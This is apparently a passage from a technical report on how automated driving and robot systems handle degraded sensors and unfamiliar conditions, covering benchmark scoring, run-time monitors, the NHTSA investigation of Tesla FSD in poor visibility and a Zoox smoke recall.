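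The definition of success also affects the results. CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, multiplies the share of the route a car completes by a penalty for infractions. Suppose an obstacle blocks the road halfway along the route, and a collision reduces the score by 35%. A car that stops in front of the obstacle scores 50%, while one that pushes past it and finishes scores 65%. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) points out the same weakness in robot navigation, where a robot that correctly stops at a gap too narrow for it looks the same as one that has failed.

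### Changes in the middle of a task

In most of the driving tests, the corruption is already present when the car sets off, but on the road the sun may come out halfway through a bend. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) compares 22 changes made before a task with 20 made during it, using simulated robot arms that pick up and place objects. It tests 17 models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Changes during the task lowered the success rate by an average of 26.5 percentage points.

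The timing of a change could matter more than its type. One model, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when the container was in an unfamiliar position from the start, but in only 29.2% when it moved during the task. When the camera was changed instead, the model succeeded in 6.3% of attempts if the change was present from the start and 60.8% if it happened during the task, possibly because the robot had already done part of the work with a familiar view. A container that moves late, however, makes the robot's earlier movements useless. Testing at only one of these times would give a misleading picture of the model.

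Using new images more often didn't always help. Many of these models plan a series of movements and carry out several before they use a new image. In five of the tests with changes during the task, the average success rate was 21.6% when the robot carried out the whole series before using a new image, 24.1% when it carried out half, and 19.2% when it carried out an eighth.

Pausing after the change had a much larger effect. It raised the success rates of four of the five models tested by 19 to 28 points, almost to their level when nothing changed. The improvement makes sense for a short camera failure, which may end during the pause. It is harder to explain for an object that has moved, because waiting doesn't bring it back. The fifth model did 15.7 points worse with a pause. A car in traffic also often can't pause.

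*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also combines changes. One model, $\pi_{0.5}$, succeeded in 70.0% of attempts with one change and 92.5% with another. If the two changes caused failures independently, about 65% of attempts should succeed with both, but only 12.5% did. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* presents such results as evidence that robustness to single changes doesn't carry over to combinations. However, all five models scored between 9% and 13% on this combination, and the benchmark has eight test tasks, so a model that always succeeded at one task and failed the other seven would score 12.5%. The combination may have made seven of the tasks nearly impossible for any of the models.

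### People and sensors together

None of these closed-loop tests varies people and sensors together. Nascimento and colleagues simulated only vehicles, the street tests involved parked cars, and the robot arms worked alone. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) describes CARLA tests in which the camera, the lidar or both are corrupted for the whole route, but the tests do not vary the people in the scene.

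Testing sensor noise and human variation separately can miss a danger that arises only when they occur together, because the delays they cause use up the same safety margin. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian comes into view 50 m ahead. Hard braking takes about 14 m, which leaves 2.6 seconds to detect the pedestrian and react. The car still stops in time if the system detects a child 1.5 seconds late, or if noise delays the detection of an adult by 1.5 seconds. But if the delays add up for a child seen through a noisy camera, the car starts to brake after 3 seconds and hits the child at about 31 km/h. Engineers could test for this in a simulator by varying the pedestrians and the corruption level together.

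A low sun can blind the camera and dazzle the driver at once, so the car may issue a takeover warning just when the driver is slowest to respond. In the DeepTake study, the experimenters scripted which hazards came with a warning, regardless of the state of the car's sensors. To test the car and driver together, researchers could connect a perception model to the driving simulator, corrupt the images it receives and let the model's failures determine when warnings come. With drivers of different ages and levels of experience, they could measure how often a late warning coincides with a slow response.

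## Can a system tell at run time that its inputs have degraded?

No test before release covers every kind of glare, dust cloud or driver, so many automated systems include a run-time monitor, which checks during operation whether a perception model's input or output is trustworthy. If the monitor in a car finds a problem, the car can slow down, switch to a backup sensor or warn the driver. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish internal monitors, which are part of the model, from external ones, which work separately and examine the model's input, intermediate signals or output. They stress that a monitor should be simple, because it has to be more reliable than the model it checks.

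### What monitors compute

The monitors that need the least computation check the raw signal. They count overexposed pixels, measure the contrast between neighbouring pixels or count the returns in a lidar scan. These checks don't take account of what is in the scene, so they can miss degradation that hides an important object. Suppose a camera with a 50-degree field of view takes images of 1,280 × 960 pixels. A car 100 m ahead covers about 26 × 22 pixels, or 0.05% of the image. Glare over 1% of the image could hide that car completely without triggering a monitor set to raise an alarm at 5% overexposed pixels. The side of a white lorry can set off a false alarm because it has as little contrast as fog. Raw-signal checks also miss shifts that leave the signal clean, such as a camera turned by half a degree.

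A second type measures the **distance from the training data**. It usually works on a list $z$ of the network's internal signals, because these reflect the content of an image better than single pixels do. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance $d$:

$$d^2 = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the signals in training, and $\Sigma$ records how much each one varies and which vary together. If two unrelated signals have standard deviations of 1 and 2, a reading that differs from the average by 3 on the first and 2 on the second has $d^2 = 3^2 + 1^2 = 10$. If the signals follow a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of training readings are that far from the average. The method can't detect concept shift when the readings stay the same. It also misses any change that the network's internal signals don't reflect, and it raises false alarms for harmless changes,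 such as an unusually bright sky.

**Model uncertainty** is a third source of warnings. The simplest version uses the model's confidence score, but Ferreira and colleagues caution that networks can be wrong with high confidence. Confidence was also an unreliable guide to the best exposure in the photographs by Yuan and colleagues. Another version, which takes more computation, compares the outputs of several separately trained networks. If five networks give a pedestrian probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.6, the same as if all five had given 0.6, but the spread shows that they disagree. Networks trained on the same data can still make the same mistake. Missed objects are even harder to catch by monitoring confidence scores, because a detector that misses a car draws no box and so produces no score to check.

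The fourth type of monitor looks for **disagreement** between sensors or over time. If a camera and a radar each miss a car in 10% of frames and their misses are independent, exactly one of them misses it in 18% of frames, and the monitor can detect the conflict. Both miss it in 1% of frames, which the monitor can't detect because the sensors agree. If they always fail together, the monitor detects none of the failures. A disagreement alone also doesn't show which sensor is right.

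A check over time compares each estimate with a prediction made from earlier frames. In the Tempe crash, a monitor could have treated the repeated reclassification of Elaine Herzberg as a sign that none of the classes was reliable. The same monitor would not have caught a steady error, such as a persistent radar ghost.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Much research on monitors measures whether they recognise inputs unlike the training data. Ferreira and colleagues argue for measuring whether they recognise wrong outputs instead, since an unusual input can be harmless and a familiar one can still produce an error. A made-up example with 1,000 frames shows the difference:

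| Input | Right output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 882 | 18 |
| Unusual | 70 | 30 |

A monitor that scored 100% at detecting unusual inputs would raise 100 alarms. The model would be right on 70 of those frames, and the monitor would miss 18 of the model's 48 errors.

The car's next step should depend on why the output is wrong. Ferreira and colleagues mention a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose model was trained on Cityscapes, which has no class for dogs. The model can't give the right answer, so the car needs a response that doesn't rely on a better estimate. If the cause is a noisy camera, a backup sensor may well supply a better estimate.

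### Misses against false alarms

Every monitor needs a threshold, and moving it to reduce false alarms makes the monitor miss more degraded inputs, and vice versa. Suppose a monitor produces one score per second, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in clear conditions and 3 in degraded ones.

| Threshold | Degraded seconds missed | False alarms per hour of clear driving |
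|---|---|---|
| 1.36 | 5% | about 320 |
| 2.33 | 25% | 36 |
| 3.72 | 76% | 0.4 |

The first row gives the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the unusual inputs, which research papers often report. For this monitor the rate is 8.8%, or one false alarm every 11 seconds, and a driver would soon stop paying attention to it.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by waiting for several high scores in a row. At the middle threshold, three independent false alarms in a row would occur about once in a million tries. Real false alarms are rarely independent, because their cause, such as a white lorry in front of the car, may persist for minutes. The rule also delays genuine warnings by at least two seconds, and usually longer, since the scores for the first three degraded seconds all exceed the threshold only 42% of the time.

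### A sharp image of an unfamiliar person

A photograph of someone in an unfamiliar type of wheelchair, taken in good light, has normal contrast, noise and exposure. A monitor tuned to blur or noise would raise an alarm for that person about as often as for anyone else. Its detection rate would therefore equal its false-alarm rate, which is 1% at the middle threshold above.

The other monitors have a better chance, but none is certain to react:

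| Monitor | Dense fog | Unfamiliar wheelchair, sharp image | Familiar image, different local custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | likely | no | no |
| Distance from training data | likely | if the internal signals differ | no |
| Model uncertainty | sometimes | sometimes | no |
| Disagreement between sensors | if one sensor still works | if only one sensor misses the person | no |

These expectations are based on how the methods work, not on measured results. Ferreira and colleagues note that a monitor's ability to detect errors may vary between threats, and they want the monitor tested on every threat identified in the safety analysis. For a pedestrian detector, that would mean measuring how often the monitor flags the detector's failures to detect children or wheelchair users, as well as how often it flags foggy images.

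A warning about an unfamiliar person is also harder to act on, because neither denoising nor a backup sensor helps. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that detecting faces instead of whole bodies could help with unfamiliar clothing, but that would miss the many pedestrians whose faces are turned away or hidden.

Of the shifts compared here, only differences in local custom become easier to detect with time, because the car can check its prediction of where someone will go a few seconds after making it. If 60% of its "will wait" predictions have been wrong since it arrived in a new town, a monitor that counts errors can detect this within a few dozen crossings. The monitor can't help the first pedestrians the car meets, and the car has no similar way to check its predictions of driver drowsiness.

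### Tesla's detector in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to supervise it. It relies on cameras alone. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is investigating whether the system detects when its cameras no longer show the road clearly.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four reported crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the analysis, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. NHTSA will also examine six more recent incidents. An engineering analysis is often the final step before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

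When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system to recognise impaired visibility and alert the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes of the same kind. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and errors of this kind don't produce a low confidence score.

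Tesla began developing an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. The company's own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented them, since an alert one second earlier could affect a crash without giving the driver time to avoid it. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated version, and in March it still did not know which vehicles had received it.

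Three out of nine is not a detection rate either, because the investigation collected crashes. It leaves out drives on which a timely alert let the driver take over, and it doesn't count false alarms. The number of crashes may also be too low. A companion NHTSA document with the same title, which closed the preliminary phase, describes limits in Tesla's data and labelling that prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged.

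NHTSA asked for the missing figures on 2 July. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it requested:

- counts of true and false positives and negatives for two versions of the monitor
- the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the data used to train and test each version
- the time from when an obstruction first comes into view until the system recognises it, and until the driver gets an alert
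- every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, with any resulting rise in misses

Neither the letter nor the two March documents give error rates, so they don't show where Tesla set its threshold or the downsides of that choice. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but the company asked for more time to gather the studies behind the changes in the last item, and NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way.

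### Tesla's case for cameras

Tesla says FSD handles most of the driving but requires an attentive driver who intervenes when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in a post quoted by Jalopnik that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio).

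If engineers know how noisy each sensor is and the errors are independent, the best combination of two sensors is never worse than the better sensor alone. A camera that is off by 2 m on average and a radar that is off by 4 m have a combined error of about 1.8 m when weighted correctly. A second sensor can still make a system worse if the software handles conflicts badly, such as by braking whenever the radar detects an object that isn't there. But without the radar, the system can't use disagreement between the radar and the cameras as a warning sign. Tesla had given NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". In its July letter, the agency asks for everything related to the document and calls it particularly relevant to how Tesla understood the limits of cameras alone.

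Tesla also said in April 2025 that a new method, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the loss of vision caused by glare. Raw counts can preserve detail that image processing would discard, but they can't recover detail lost when a pixel saturates or when fog or dust blocks the view. NHTSA has asked for a technical description and test results.

Tesla bases its broader argument on crash statistics. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), it reports 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with about 2.1 million for its cars driven manually with active safety features, a ratio of 2.4 to 2.7. Drivers choose when to use FSD, so the two sets of miles may differ in difficulty, and an average over all conditions is a poor measure of safety in fog. If 0.5% of miles were driven in poor visibility and crashes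 were 20 times as frequent on those miles, the overall crash rate would be only about 10% higher than if poor visibility had no effect.

### A robotaxi in the smoke

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled all 105 of its vehicles in July 2026 because their software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) gives Zoox's account of an incident on 20 June. An empty robotaxi drove into an active fire scene that was hidden by smoke and not yet coned off. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed out with guidance from a remote employee. Firefighters or other responders put cones across two of the three lanes.

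Zoox found no injuries and no similar event in its records. It first strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from fires, then released new software to the whole fleet on 15 July, 25 days after the event. The company says the update improves the cars' existing ability to detect smoke. The report leaves the field for the cause blank, so it doesn't show whether the perception software missed the smoke, or recognised it and the planner continued anyway.

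After a monitor fails, FSD depends on a human to take over, while the Zoox car had to respond on its own, and it stopped. But a car that stops in the middle of a fire scene can block the people working there, so a robotaxi's alarm has to come early enough for the car to stop before it reaches the smoke. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) adds that the top US auto safety official had warned a week earlier of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders.

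### When the warning comes late

With a driver as the fallback, a slow monitor and a slow person use up the same few seconds. To see what the wide spread of takeover times does, take two drivers whose typical (median) times are 2 and 4 seconds, and let each vary around that value on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 0.4. The table gives the chance that each reacts too late, depending on how long before the last safe moment the alert comes:

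| Alert before the last safe moment | Faster driver too late | Slower driver too late |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 0.1% | 8% |
| 5 seconds | 1% | 29% |
| 3 seconds | 16% | 76% |

If dust delays the alert from 5 seconds to 3, the faster driver still usually copes and the slower one usually doesn't.

The form of the alert also matters. In its letter, NHTSA notes that Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime, and asks for the reasons and any safety tests. Drivers respond faster to a warning they can hear or feel, and a silent yellow message is easy to miss if the driver is looking out of the side window. The agency also suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle. It wants Tesla to justify public statements including Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

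Some drivers won't respond at all. In October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked police car at a closed-off accident scene in Fairfield, California, according to Digital Trends. The driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active, and there is no evidence yet that poor visibility played a part.

A car could ease off the accelerator at the first weak sign of degradation, without waiting for the driver, and sound an alert only when the evidence is stronger. A false alarm from a weak sign would then slow the car slightly instead of eroding the driver's trust. Slowing from 110 km/h to 80 km/h increases the time to reach a stationary obstacle 150 m ahead from 4.9 seconds to 6.8 seconds.
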